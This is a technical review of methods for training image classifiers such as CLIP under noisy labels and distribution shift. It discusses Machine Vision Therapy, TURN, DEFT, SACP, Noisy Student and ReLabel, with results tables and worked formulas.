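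This would also explain why examples from a different domain worked as well as examples from the target domain. If that result holds generally, users could reuse one labelled set for several shifts, which would greatly reduce the amount of labelling. Adding more examples helped slightly up to four pairs. Beyond that, accuracy fell and MMICL sometimes answered with something other than "True" or "False", so the theorem's prediction of better answers with unlimited examples did not hold for this model. In contrast, when answers were averaged over more repeated questions, accuracy rose steadily at first and then levelled off.

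### Failures

Huang and colleagues did not fine-tune on iWildCam, a dataset of animal photographs taken by cameras in the wild, because they feared that the remaining wrong labels would mislead the classifier. Correction had raised the accuracy of the labels from 13.4% to only 25.0%.

That was a sensible precaution, but it left fine-tuning untested on iWildCam, the hardest case. Fine-tuning might have helped there too. On ImageNet-C's most severe glass blur, only 29.4% of the labels were right, yet the fine-tuned classifier's accuracy on those images rose from 25.4% to 30.2%. Before deciding whether to train on corrected labels, a user would also need to check their accuracy against some human labels set aside for that purpose.

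Smaller classifiers had more mixed results. CLIP ViT-B/32 improved on all the ImageNet sets, for example from 32.2% to 38.8% on ImageNet-A, but its accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 65.0% to 59.5%, most likely because the corrected labels there were only 60.4% accurate. On DomainBed, its average accuracy did not improve, even though the corrected labels were more accurate than its original predictions.

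| Benchmark | Original ViT-B/32 | Corrected labels | ViT-B/32 after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 77.5% | 85.7% | 80.9% |
| PACS | 94.4% | 97.1% | 91.1% |
| OfficeHome | 79.8% | 84.4% | 82.0% |
| DomainNet | 52.9% | 53.1% | 51.2% |
| Average of all 17 tests | 74.8% | 78.5% | 74.8% |

The training itself is a likely cause of the drop on PACS. Label errors can't explain it, because 97.1% of the labels were right. Huang and colleagues trained the smaller classifiers for 20 epochs instead of three, with a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, 200 times the rate they used for ViT-L/14. Large changes to the weights may have fitted the classifier to the styles in its fine-tuning images and erased features it needed for the missing style. A run with the gentler settings would show whether this was the problem.

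The method also failed with a 50-layer ResNet version of CLIP, whose accuracy on MNIST's handwritten digits fell from 58.5% to 47.3%. The labels were 50.8% accurate. ViT-L/14 improved on the same digits even though the labels were much less accurate than its own predictions, again perhaps partly because its weights changed so little.

### The test with unknown classes

To test OOD detection, Huang and colleagues treated 60% of the classes as known and the rest as unknown. They compared three scores for deciding whether an image belongs to a known class: the classifier's confidence, the multimodal model's probability of "True", and the average of the two. For each score, they plotted F1 at thresholds from 0 to 1.

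On ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V, the multimodal model did better than the classifier at low thresholds and worse at high ones. The average of their scores had the best F1 around the middle of the range. All three scores were less effective on ImageNet-Sketch and MNIST, which Huang and colleagues attribute partly to low classification accuracy and partly to the simplicity of line drawings.

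F1 can be misleading here because its baseline is high. If 60% of the images show known classes and F1 counts those as positives, a detector that accepts every image has 60% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 75%. The height of the F1 peak matters more than the threshold where it occurs, because rescaling a score moves its best threshold without changing how it ranks the images. AUROC would compare the rankings directly.

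The averaged score needs the multimodal model for every new image, so a user who keeps only the fine-tuned classifier cannot use this detector. The experiment did not test whether fine-tuning improves the classifier's own ability to detect unknown classes. Fine-tuning could reduce that ability if the unlabelled images include unknown classes, because the therapy step labels every image as a known class. For example, a classifier trained on bears labelled "husky" could become more confident that bears are huskies.

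### How new the test images were

In the ImageNet experiments, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned and tested CLIP on separate parts of the same dataset. They seem to have fine-tuned a separate copy for each dataset. The 68.8% on ImageNet-V is therefore the accuracy of a copy adapted using unlabelled ImageNet-V images. This setting is realistic for a company that can collect pictures from its new cameras in advance, but the result does not show how the classifier would handle an unanticipated shift. It also does not show whether the copy adapted to unusual viewpoints still does well on ordinary photographs. DomainBed is better evidence about unfamiliar shifts, and the average gain there was 3.4 points.

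ImageNet-V has a more specific problem, a lack of variety. It contains 10,000 computer-generated images of only 100 objects, all on a white background. The objects are divided among 85 classes, so at least 70 classes must contain only one object. The 100 views of each object are also similar, because they come from a narrow range of angles that mislead a classifier. One rotation angle typically varies by about 22 degrees around its average, and the other two by only about 3 and 7 degrees.

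If Huang and colleagues divided the images at random, the classifier was tested on the same bus it had trained on, from nearly the same direction. This could explain how it exceeded the 62.1% accuracy of its labels. If MMICL recognised the bus in 60% of the views and made scattered errors in the rest, CLIP could learn the majority answer and apply it to all of them. The improvement might be much smaller on a bus it had not trained on. The later *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* introduced a collection of 1,000 objects in 100 classes, which would allow training on some objects of a class and testing on others.

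Another table gives results on the "full test set" of each dataset. CLIP improved from 51.5% to 68.6% on ImageNet-V, from 70.8% to 75.3% on ImageNet-A and from 59.6% to 61.9% on Sketch. Huang and colleagues do not say that they removed the fine-tuning images, so these sets may include them. If so, the effect was probably small for ViT-L/14, because its scores are close to its scores on the separate test images. Any overlap would also matter less than usual, because the classifier was trained on a model's labels for those images, not the true labels.

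The smaller classifiers' results are more concerning. The 50-layer ResNet gained 13.1 points on ImageNet-V2 but only 6.6 on the validation set, even though its corrected labels were more accurate on the validation set (76.2% against 70.8%). ViT-B/32 showed the same pattern, with gains of 9.9 and 3.4 points. Overlap between the V2 training and test images could produce such a difference, but so could other training details that the paper does not give.

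### Correction or copying

The multimodal model may have a better image encoder than the classifier. If so, training CLIP on the multimodal model's labels would transfer some of its ability, even without a transition matrix or carefully chosen examples. This is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs. Huang and colleagues write that the fine-tuned classifier "distills the knowledge", and they trained the smaller classifiers for longer so that these would match the multimodal model.

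MMICL takes its image encoder from BLIP-2, an earlier multimodal model whose larger versions use EVA's ViT-g. As a classifier, that encoder beat CLIP ViT-L/14 by 13 points on ImageNet-V. MMICL's corrections may also have benefited from human labels for ImageNet classes, since *MMICL* (2023) lists instructions for classifying images from MiniImageNet, a labelled subset of ImageNet.

The results for different classifiers support this explanation. On ImageNet-V2, the ResNet, ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 were originally 52.6% to 70.2% accurate, but the corrected labels were 70.8% to 71.0% accurate for all three. The final labels seem to have depended much more on MMICL than on the classifier it was supposed to correct. Otter builds on OpenFlamingo, which uses CLIP ViT-L/14 as its encoder, and it improved CLIP by only 3.9 points on ImageNet-V.

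Copying a stronger encoder can't explain all of the accuracy gains. EVA's ViT-g also improved after Machine Vision Therapy with MMICL, from 64.9% to 70.6% on ImageNet-V and from 69.4% to 75.0% on ImageNet-A. Otter raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-A by 4.2 points. In both cases, the teacher's encoder was probably no better than the classifier's. The language model may have added useful information, or the classifiers may have improved through exposure to the new images.

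Two controls would help to separate these effects. One is self-training on CLIP's uncorrected predictions for the same images. The other is plain distillation, in which EVA's ViT-g labels the images as an ordinary classifier. If distillation worked as well as the full method, the transition matrix, the prompts and the language model would have added little.

Two papers give good reason to expect some benefit without a multimodal model. *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* (2025) surveys many methods that train models such as CLIP on their own pseudo-labels, and warns that distribution shift makes those labels noisy. *Handling Imbalanced Pseudolabels for Vision-Language Models* (2025) also trains on pseudo-labels, but accounts for the classes CLIP confuses by using a matrix of margins in the training loss, rather than asking another model to choose between them. To limit the spread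 of errors, it trains separate parts of the network on the most reliable pseudo-labels and on the rest.

Some methods leave the model's weights unchanged. *Domain Recentering and Confidence-Weighted Prior Calibration for Vision-Language Models* (2026) models the structure of CLIP's features on unlabelled target images and corrects CLIP's bias towards certain classes. This raised CLIP's average accuracy over four ImageNet shifts without training or a relabelling model. Because the method needs so little computation, it is a useful baseline for Machine Vision Therapy.

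Better labels also do not guarantee a better classifier. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) adapted CLIP to a different task, recognising several objects in one image. Its improved pseudo-labels did not help CLIP until training also included blended images with more than one object.

Newer multimodal models could make better corrections than MMICL, but they may not be the best choice for relabelling. On the ImageNet photographs that Kisel and colleagues relabelled by hand, the largest SigLIP 2 model they tested reached 87.1% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for GPT-4o and 76.7% for the open model Qwen3-VL. Distillation from SigLIP 2 would therefore be a stronger baseline for ordinary photographs than distillation from EVA's older ViT-g.

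The multimodal models did better on images with one correct class and a wrong original label. GPT-4o was right on 38.3% of these, compared with 33.9% for SigLIP 2 and 26.8% for EVA-02, which was trained on ImageNet's labels. Kisel and colleagues also asked annotators to recheck single-label images where GPT-4o disagreed with the new human labels. In about half of these cases, the annotators adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own. A multimodal model may therefore be most useful for a small number of disputed images, where its errors differ from those of the classifier and the people who labelled the data.

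## Cleaning noisy labels before full fine-tuning

Machine Vision Therapy starts from images without human labels, so it has to produce a label for every image it trains on. When a dataset already has labels and only some are wrong, a method can instead use a pre-trained model to find the suspicious labels, then fine-tune on the remaining images. TURN and DEFT, both from 2024, do this. They clean the labels before updating all the model's weights because full fine-tuning on wrong labels can ruin the features that made the model useful.

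### How full fine-tuning distorts good features

Full fine-tuning can lower out-of-distribution accuracy even when every label is right. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared it with linear probing on ten distribution shifts, all with known classes. For one shift, they trained models on DomainNet's sketches and tested them on its other image styles. They also tested LP-FT, which is linear probing followed by full fine-tuning.

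| Method | Average ID accuracy | Average OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| LP-FT | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Kumar and colleagues explain the OOD loss with a simple linear model. A matrix $B$ turns an image $x$ into features, and the final layer $v$ turns the features into an output, $v^\top Bx$. If the rows of $X$ are the training images and $Y$ holds their correct outputs, the slope of the squared error with respect to $B$ is

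$$2v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X$$

Because of the $X$ at the end, training can change $B$ only in directions that occur in the training images. The features stay the same in all other directions, but the final layer that uses them has changed.

Suppose images have two properties, $x_1$, which varies in the training photographs, and $x_2$, which is zero in all of them but matters in drawings. The correct output is $2x_1 + 2x_2$, and pre-training has produced the feature $x_1 + x_2$, so the final layer only needs to multiply by 2. Linear probing learns this from the photographs alone and is therefore also correct on drawings. Full fine-tuning, with a final weight that starts at zero, changes the weight and the feature together, ending with a weight of about 1.25 and the feature $1.6x_1 + x_2$. The output is still correct for photographs, since 1.25 × 1.6 = 2, but for drawings it includes $1.25x_2$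 instead of $2x_2$. If full fine-tuning starts from the probe's weight of 2, there is no error on the photographs, so nothing changes.

Kumar and colleagues proved that, with perfect pre-trained features and an ordinary random start for the final layer, the OOD error of full fine-tuning stays above zero throughout training in this linear setting, so early stopping can't eliminate it. In their experiments, even when they used OOD accuracy to choose the stopping point and learning rate, full fine-tuning averaged only 61.3%, against 67.1% for linear probing.

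Full fine-tuning sometimes beats linear probing. It did better on ImageNet-V2 and on CIFAR-10.1, a new set of images collected much like CIFAR-10, where the shift is small. Linear probing freezes the pretrained features, which limits how well a model can fit a new task. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, it reached 91.8% accuracy, compared with 97.3% for full fine-tuning.

Another remedy is to average CLIP's weights from before and after fine-tuning, which gives a good balance of in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, according to *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (2025). Neither weight averaging nor LP-FT deals with wrong labels.

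### Why wrong labels make it worse

LP-FT protects the features because the probe leaves little error for full fine-tuning to correct. But a linear probe on good features can't fit most wrong labels, so the error on those images remains large. Full fine-tuning then changes the features to fit the wrong labels.

The results in *Label Noise: Ignorance Is Bliss* (2024) fit this explanation. The paper compares linear probing with LP-FT on the human labels of CIFAR-10N, starting from a small version of DINOv2.

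| Training labels | Noise rate | Linear probing | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CIFAR-10 labels | treated as 0% | 96.1% | 98.2% |
| Majority vote of three workers | 9% | 94.8% | 93.3% |
| A wrong answer wherever any worker gave one | 40% | 91.1% | 67.4% |

Full fine-tuning improves accuracy when the labels are clean, but here it lowers accuracy at a noise rate of just 9%, and by almost 24 points at 40%. The test images came from CIFAR-10 itself, so the table measures ID accuracy, not OOD robustness.

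### TURN: probe, select, fine-tune, repeat

The choice between probing and full fine-tuning depends on the noise rate, which is usually unknown. Ahn, Kim and colleagues designed TURN for this situation in *Fine-tuning Pre-trained Models for Robustness under Noisy Labels* (2024). They had seen that full fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 made the classes form clearer clusters in the feature space when 10% of the labels were flipped, but mixed the classes together when 90% were flipped.

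TURN first trains a linear probe on all the images. Instead of cross-entropy it uses a loss that responds less to improbable labels:

$$\ell = \frac{1-p^{q}}{q}$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gives the recorded label, and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p^q$. If $q$ is 0.5 and the model gives a label a probability of 0.01, the gradient from that label is a tenth as large as it would be under cross-entropy.

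TURN then computes the ordinary cross-entropy loss of every image. The loss is usually low for a correctly labelled husky and high for a wolf labelled "husky". For each recorded class, TURN fits two bell curves to the losses and keeps the images with a probability above 0.6 of belonging to the curve with the lower mean. It draws the same number of these images from every class, so if the smallest class has 200 likely clean images, it draws 200 from each. TURN then trains all the weights on this selection for one pass. It repeats the selection before each pass, so an image left out of one pass can be used in a later one.

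TURN discards images but never relabels them. Ahn and colleagues tested it with six pre-trained models. The table gives the CIFAR-100 results for a medium-sized CLIP image network. "Best alternative" is the highest score among the other methods, whether they used probing or full fine-tuning.

| Noise in the training labels | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | Best alternative | TURN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
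| 60% uniform | 80.2% | 74.2% | 81.6% | 84.1% |
| 90% uniform | 26.8% | 52.2% | 69.6% | 72.6% |
| 40% flipped to particular classes | 64.3% | 54.0% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| 40% dependent on the image | 72.7% | 63.1% | 72.7% | 81.0% |

A model can learn from labels that are 90% wrong when the wrong ones are spread evenly over 99 classes, because the correct label is then about 11 times as common as any particular wrong one.

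Ahn and colleagues also removed parts of TURN at 90% noise, which shows how much the order matters.

| Procedure | ViT-B/16 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated cleaning and full fine-tuning, no probe | 45.5% | 30.1% |
| Probe, then full fine-tuning without cleaning | 45.9% | 47.5% |
| Probe, one round of cleaning, full fine-tuning | 83.0% | 60.8% |
| Probe, repeated cleaning and full fine-tuning | 83.3% | 72.2% |

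Without the probe, the first selection relies on an untrained final layer, whose losses carry no information about which labels are wrong. The benefit of the probe is also lost if full fine-tuning then uses uncleaned labels. But a probe trained with the same noise-tolerant loss, without cleaning or full fine-tuning, scored 81.2% with ViT-B/16 and 65.5% with CLIP. Most of the accuracy was therefore available from frozen features, and cleaning mainly allowed full fine-tuning to add the last few points safely.

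TURN's gains on real label errors were small. Its best scores beat the best alternative by 0.1 to 2.1 points on Clothing1M and by 0.2 to 1.7 points on part of WebVision, a set of images from web searches. With a 50-layer ResNet on Clothing1M, linear probing reached only 7.1%, which is chance with 14 classes, so it could hardly have identified wrong labels. TURN scored 66.3% in that case, almost the same as the 66.2% from full fine-tuning with the noise-tolerant loss alone.

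Discarding images saves time. At 90% noise, TURN took about an eighth as long as UNICON, which predicts new labels for suspect images, and was 2.7 points more accurate. The comparison is not entirely even, because Ahn and colleagues had limited computing power and so used only linear probing for UNICON and DivideMix in the main experiments.

Ahn and colleagues point out that all of TURN's test images followed the same distribution as the training images. The results therefore do not establish that the method is robust to out-of-distribution images, even though it takes its order of steps from research on distribution shift.

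### DEFT: a positive and a negative prompt for each class

High loss is an imperfect sign of a wrong label, because a correctly labelled picture of a rare bird can have a high loss too. In *Vision-Language Models are Strong Noisy Label Detectors*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2024) instead use the associations CLIP has learned between images and class names. Their method, DEFT, learns two prompts for each class. Each prompt is the class name preceded by adjustable vectors in place of ordinary words.

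The positive prompt should resemble images of the class, and the negative prompt acts as a threshold. If $I$ is the image vector and $T_k^+$ and $T_k^-$ are the vectors of the two prompts for the recorded class $k$, DEFT keeps the image when

$$\text{sim}(I, T_k^+) > \text{sim}(I, T_k^-)$$

where sim is the cosine similarity that CLIP uses for classification. For example, a picture labelled "husky" stays if its similarity is 0.30 to the positive husky prompt and 0.27 to the negative one. Because the threshold comes from a prompt, it differs from image to image, and nobody has to supply the noise rate.

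To learn the prompts, DEFT needs examples of right and wrong labels. Wrong ones are easy to make: a class picked at random for an image is almost certainly wrong when there are 100 to choose from. For right ones, DEFT begins with the recorded labels and refines them with CLIP's own predictions. Softmax turns the two similarities into a probability $p_k$ that label $k$ is right for the image, and the loss on each image is

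$$-\log p_{\hat{y}} - \log(1 - p_{\bar{y}})$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the presumed right label and $\bar{y}$ is the random one. During this stage CLIP's original weights stay frozen, and only the prompts and a small set of added vectors in the image network train. DEFT then removes those added vectors, attaches a new final layer and fully fine-tunes the network on the images it kept.

CLIP's predictions help train the detector, but they don't replace any label in the final training set. DEFT keeps the selected images with their recorded labels and discards the rest. The table shows its results with 60% uniform noise. Precision is the share of kept images whose labels are correct, and recall is the share of correctly labelled images that DEFT keeps.

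| Dataset | Precision | Recall | Full fine-tuning, all images | Best alternative | DEFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 97.0% | 97.3% | 81.1% | 85.2% | 85.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 97.2% | 95.4% | 73.2% | 73.7% | 80.6% |
| Stanford Cars | 98.6% | 95.6% | 71.7% | 79.1% | 85.7% |
| CUB-200-2011 (birds) | 93.9% | 96.4% | 55.4% | 63.3% | 73.1% |

On the bird images, selecting examples with low loss gave 84.1% precision and 82.0% recall, even though the method was given the noise rate. Keeping only the images whose label matched CLIP's prediction gave 99.5% precision but discarded nearly half the correctly labelled images.

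With 20% noise, DEFT led the best alternative by only 0.2 to 1.0 points. On datasets with real labelling errors, it led by 1.4 points on CIFAR-100N, 0.3 on Clothing1M and 0.2 on WebVision. On these datasets, DEFT also required the recorded label to match the model's prediction, because the errors were harder to detect.

DEFT can select images for another network to train on. Wei, Li and colleagues compared the results with TURN's published scores on Clothing1M. DEFT scored higher with a 50-layer ResNet (70.8% against 66.3%) and two other networks, but slightly lower with ViT-B/16 (69.8% against 70.3%). DEFT has an advantage here besides its selection rule, since it always uses CLIP to pick the images, while TURN uses the network it is training.

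Like TURN's, DEFT's accuracy gains were shown only on clean ID test images, so they do not establish OOD robustness. Its selection could even reduce accuracy under a distribution shift. The few correctly labelled images that a detector discards are probably unusual ones, such as a bird seen from behind, and these may be the most useful for training a classifier that will face different images.

### Keeping the encoders frozen

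Discarding also wastes pictures. With 60% noise, DEFT trains on only about 41% of the bird images. Geng, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Model the Annotation, Not the Noise*, keep every image and relabel it by degrees. Their method, SACP, trains only a prompt for CLIP and a small model of the annotation errors, which estimates a separate set of transition probabilities for each image. The new label for image $i$ combines the classifier's probability $p_{ik}$ for class $k$ with the chance $T_{ik\tilde{y}}$ that class $k$ would receive the recorded label $\tilde{y}$:

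$$q_{ik} = \frac{p_{ik}\,T_{ik\tilde{y}}}{\sum_c p_{ic}\,T_{ic\tilde{y}}}$$

Suppose an image is labelled "wolf", but the classifier gives it a 70% probability of being a husky and a 30% probability of being a wolf. Suppose also that annotators would call this animal "wolf" 20% of the time if it were a husky and 70% of the time if it were a wolf. The new label is then 40% husky and 60% wolf.

Geng and colleagues trained on 16 images per class. On a set of cat and dog breeds with half the labels changed to similar classes, SACP scored 89.5% and the next-best method 79.3%. On food pictures with real labelling errors, the lead was only 0.8 points (77.7% against 76.9%). Training leaves the image and text networks unchanged, so wrong labels cannot distort their features. It is unknown whether this preserves accuracy under distribution shift, because Geng and colleagues too tested only on clean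 in-distribution images.

### How much good features do without cleaning

Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) found in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* that pre-training alone gives considerable protection against label noise. They pre-trained a network on small versions of ImageNet images, fine-tuned it on CIFAR with 0% to 100% of the labels randomised, and summarised its test error across that range.

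| Test error on | No correction | Forward correction | Gold Loss Correction, 5% trusted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, from scratch | 28.7% | 25.5% | 14.0% |
| CIFAR-10, pre-trained | 15.9% | 15.7% | 7.2% |
| CIFAR-100, from scratch | 55.4% | 52.6% | 46.8% |
| CIFAR-100, pre-trained | 39.1% | 42.8% | 33.7% |

Pre-training without correction outperformed training from scratch with forward correction, and adding forward correction to pre-training helped little or did harm. Trusted labels were still valuable. Removing the ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10 did not weaken the protection against label noise, so that protection did not come simply from pre-training on related classes.

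Part of the benefit may come from shorter training. The pre-trained networks trained on the noisy labels for 10 epochs, while the networks trained from scratch had 100 epochs and therefore far more time to memorise those labels. A network trained from scratch with early stopping would be a fairer baseline.

Self-supervised pre-training needs no labels, so it can use images whose labels are in doubt. Szczecina, Pellegrino and Fieguth (2025) tested this in *Pre-Train To Gain* with SimCLR, which trains a network to give similar features to two altered copies of the same picture and different features to different pictures. They pre-trained an 18-layer ResNet with SimCLR for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10's training images, then trained it for 10 epochs on the noisy labels without cleaning them.

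| Uniform noise | From scratch | ImageNet weights | SimCLR on the same images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.3% | 89.4% | 88.6% |
| 40% | 73.0% | 81.9% | 82.8% |
| 60% | 59.5% | 74.0% | 77.5% |
| 80% | 27.3% | 33.7% | 57.2% |

The gain over training from scratch grew from 5 points with the original labels to 30 points at 80% noise. Gains were smaller on labels with human errors, at 6.0 points on the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels and 3.7 on CIFAR-100N. The baseline is also weak, since ten epochs from scratch reached 83.3% on the original labels, whereas the 34-layer ResNet in the CIFAR-10N experiments reached 92.9%. The extra 100 epochs may therefore help partly by making up for too little training.

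When Szczecina and colleagues extended the supervised stage to 100 epochs, the pre-trained network still did better, but it too began to overfit the wrong labels, though more slowly. Good features also make label errors easier to find. At 60% noise, confident learning detected them with an F1 of 0.91 using the SimCLR network, compared with 0.83 using the network trained from scratch.

The label-noise experiments of Hendrycks and colleagues and of Szczecina and colleagues did not use shifted test images, so they do not establish out-of-distribution robustness. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025), pre-training raised an 18-layer ResNet's accuracy from 62.4% to 81.5% on datasets with controlled shifts and from 53.9% to 61.6% on real-world ones, without added label noise. Pre-training may not help as much when label noise and shift occur together,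 especially if the pre-training data contain errors, which Chen and colleagues found harmful on shifted images.

### Noisy labels and shifted images in one test

Even studies that cover both label noise and distribution shift may not combine them. *Data Agent* (2026), which selects useful training images as a network learns, reports better results on ImageNet-R and two other difficult test sets after training on 60% to 90% of ImageNet. This suggests that leaving images out need not hurt OOD accuracy. It tests 20% label noise separately, on Tiny-ImageNet, where its method improved accuracy by more than 8 points over earlier selection methods.

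Lu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization*, combine label noise with distribution shift. They flipped 25% of the training labels in three DomainBed benchmarks and tested on a style or source of images that the network had not trained on. Their method, SEPL, takes a 50-layer ResNet already trained on the noisy labels, freezes it and trains a small classifier at each of six depths. It keeps the images on which the classifiers' combined prediction is least certain, but replaces their labels with model-generated ones for training.

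| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Best training recipe without SEPL | With SEPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 76.7% | 82.4% | 83.7% |
| VLCS | 77.4% | 77.6% | 78.7% |
| OfficeHome | 60.7% | 66.3% | 67.5% |

SEPL raises OOD accuracy on known classes by 1.1 to 1.3 points over the recipe it builds on. It is less clear how much of that gain comes from handling the suspect labels. In one preliminary test on PACS, that step raised OOD accuracy from 83.2% to 85.2%. But in Lu and Wang's ablation of the full method, which started from ordinary training, the six classifiers scored 80.1% without this step and 81.0% with it. Most of the improvement came from how SEPL weighs the six predictions. SEPL also treated 25% of the images as suspect, which matches the true noise rate, a number that a user would normally have to guess.

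SEPL never updates the main network after setting the suspect labels aside, so the network keeps the features it learned from the noisy data. SEPL supports the idea that handling wrong labels can help on shifted images, but it does not test the sequence that TURN and DEFT use. A direct test would fine-tune all the weights on photographs with noisy labels, once with cleaning and once without, and compare the two networks using a linear probe on drawings of the same classes.

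## Relabelling ImageNet by model

TURN and DEFT treat each label as either right or wrong. Many ImageNet labels are neither, because the photograph shows several of the 1,000 classes and the label names only one. A picture labelled "ox", for example, may also show a barn and a fence. Since 2019, researchers have used models to label extra training images, label separate regions of an image, and list every class in an image. These projects build on each other. The network from Noisy Student (2019) labelled regions for ReLabel (2021), and ReLabel's output helped train the labeller for a multi-label version of ImageNet in 2026.

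### Noisy Student: labels for extra images

Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, added images from JFT, a private Google collection of about 300 million pictures. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a teacher network on ImageNet's labelled images.
2. Use the teacher's class probabilities for the extra images as soft pseudo-labels, which can divide their weight among several classes.
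3. Train a student network, at least as large as the teacher, on both sets of images.
4. Make the student the new teacher and repeat.

The "noise" in the name refers to random changes to the student's images, such as lower contrast, and to randomly switching off parts of the student network during training, not to wrong labels. Without this noise, a student that matched its teacher would have nothing left to learn, because the slope $p - y$ would be zero. Suppose the teacher assigns the husky class a probability of 0.9 on a clean picture of a husky, and the student assigns it 0.6 on a low-contrast copy. The slope is then −0.3, so training raises the student's husky score on that copy.

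The method raised the accuracy of EfficientNet-L2, a network with 480 million weights, from 85.5% to 88.4% on the ordinary validation images. Accuracy rose much more on shifted images of known classes, from 49.6% to 83.7% on ImageNet-A and from 62.6% to 76.5% on ImageNet-C.

Each comparison uses the same architecture, so model size cannot explain these gains. However, the extra images, their labels, the disturbances and the repeated rounds all changed together. Xie and colleagues separated some of these factors using a smaller network, EfficientNet-B5. Its ordinary accuracy was 84.0% without the method and 85.1% with it, but only 84.3% when they removed the disturbances from the extra images. Most of this gain therefore depended on the disturbances. These tests did not include shifted images, so it is unknown how much each factor contributed to the 34-point gain on ImageNet-A.

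Other results suggest that the pseudo-labels could not replace human ones. A small network reached 72.6% when trained only on the pseudo-labelled images, 77.3% with ImageNet's own labels and 77.9% with both. Extra data can also help without a teacher. A different network, trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures with users' tags, scored 61.0% on ImageNet-A. The student had a small direct advantage on ImageNet-C because its training included changes in brightness and contrast, two of the test's corruptions.

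Many of the JFT images belong to no ImageNet class. When Xie and colleagues trained on images that the teacher classified with low confidence, assigning each image to its most probable class could lower accuracy, but using soft labels did not. A soft label for an unfamiliar animal can give small probabilities to several known animals, so the student is less likely to learn a definite mistake.

### ReLabel: labels for regions

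ImageNet training usually uses a random crop of each picture but keeps the label of the whole picture. *Re-labeling ImageNet* (Yun, Oh et al., 2021) estimated that 8% of these crops miss the labelled object entirely. For example, if a picture labelled "ox" also shows a barn, a crop may contain only the barn, which trains the network to classify barns as oxen.

Their method, ReLabel, uses the EfficientNet-L2 from Noisy Student as the relabelling model. Such a classifier normally averages its features over the whole image before choosing a class. Yun and colleagues removed this averaging step, so the network produces class scores for each cell of a 15 × 15 grid. During training, they pool the scores within each crop and convert them into a soft label with softmax, so a crop of the barn gets a label that is mostly "barn".

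The relabelling model can assign several classes to an image even though each of its training images had only one label. If annotators label some pictures that show both an ox and a barn "ox" and others "barn", the model learns to divide its probability between the two classes.

Yun and colleagues varied the form of the labels and trained a 50-layer ResNet on each version. With the original human labels, its accuracy was 77.5%. Replacing each label with the labelling model's single best class for the whole image left accuracy unchanged. Allowing several classes per image raised accuracy to 78.5%, labelling each crop with one class gave 78.4%, and doing both gave 78.9%.

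In tests on shifted and altered images, labels and other changes can have different effects. Each row of the table adds a change to the row above. CutMix pastes part of one training picture into another and mixes their labels. The background challenge places objects on backgrounds chosen to mislead the classifier.

| Training of the ResNet-50 | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C | Background challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
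| Original labels | 4.9% | 27.9% | 25.9% |
| ReLabel | 7.1% | 28.1% | 34.6% |
| ReLabel and CutMix | 11.4% | 47.5% | 34.1% |
| ReLabel, CutMix and extra images | 24.8% | 54.2% | 36.0% |

The new labels barely improved robustness to corruption, whereas CutMix improved it by 19.4 points. Against misleading backgrounds, the new labels accounted for 8.7 of the 10.1 points gained. This makes sense because labelling a crop of background as "ox" teaches the model the kind of spurious cue that the background challenge exposes. CutMix's contribution is less certain than the table suggests, since Yun and colleagues also changed the optimiser (the rule for updating weights) when they added it.

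Even the second row does not separate the effect of the labels from the effect of extra data. The ResNet was trained only on ImageNet's images, but the model that relabelled them had been trained on JFT. When a weaker model trained without JFT did the relabelling, the ResNet's ordinary accuracy fell to 76.1%, below its accuracy with the original labels.

### A list of classes for every training image

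ReLabel's labels depend on the crop, and their values must add up to one, so a clearly visible barn reduces the weight given to an equally visible ox. Chen, Harun and Kanan (2026), in *Unlocking ImageNet's Multi-Object Nature*, instead gave each of the 1.28 million training images a set of labels in which several classes can have high values at once.

They first look for objects without using any labels. DINOv3 or one of its predecessors turns each small patch of an image into a feature vector $f_i$. A method called MaskCut computes the similarity of every pair of patches and then solves for a vector $x$ with one entry per patch:

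$$W_{ij} = \frac{f_i\cdot f_j}{\|f_i\|\,\|f_j\|}, \qquad (D-W)x = \lambda Dx$$

Before solving for $x$, MaskCut sets similarities above a threshold to 1 and the rest to nearly zero. $D$ is the diagonal matrix of $W$'s row totals. The solution with the second-smallest $\lambda$ divides the patches into two groups that have little in common. Patches with an above-average value in $x$ form one group, and simple rules decide which group is the object, such as that an object should not cover most of the image's corners. MaskCut then removes that object's patches from the comparison and repeats the search. In the ox picture, it might find the ox first and the barn second.

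Chen and colleagues next train a classifier for regions. Giving every region the image's original label would train the classifier to label the barn as an ox, so they train it only on regions to which ReLabel's grid assigns the original label with a probability above 0.75. The classifier is a small two-layer network that takes DINOv3's features as input. They then apply it to every region, including those they left out of training.

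For each class $c$, the final label takes the highest probability from any region, and the original class gets a value of 1:

$$\hat{y}_c = \max\left(\max_i p_i(c),\ y_c\right)$$

If the region classifier gives the ox 0.92 and the barn 0.85, the label becomes 1 for ox and 0.85 for barn. Training uses binary cross-entropy, which asks a separate yes-or-no question about each class:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_c \left[\hat{y}_c\log p_c + (1-\hat{y}_c)\log(1-p_c)\right]$$

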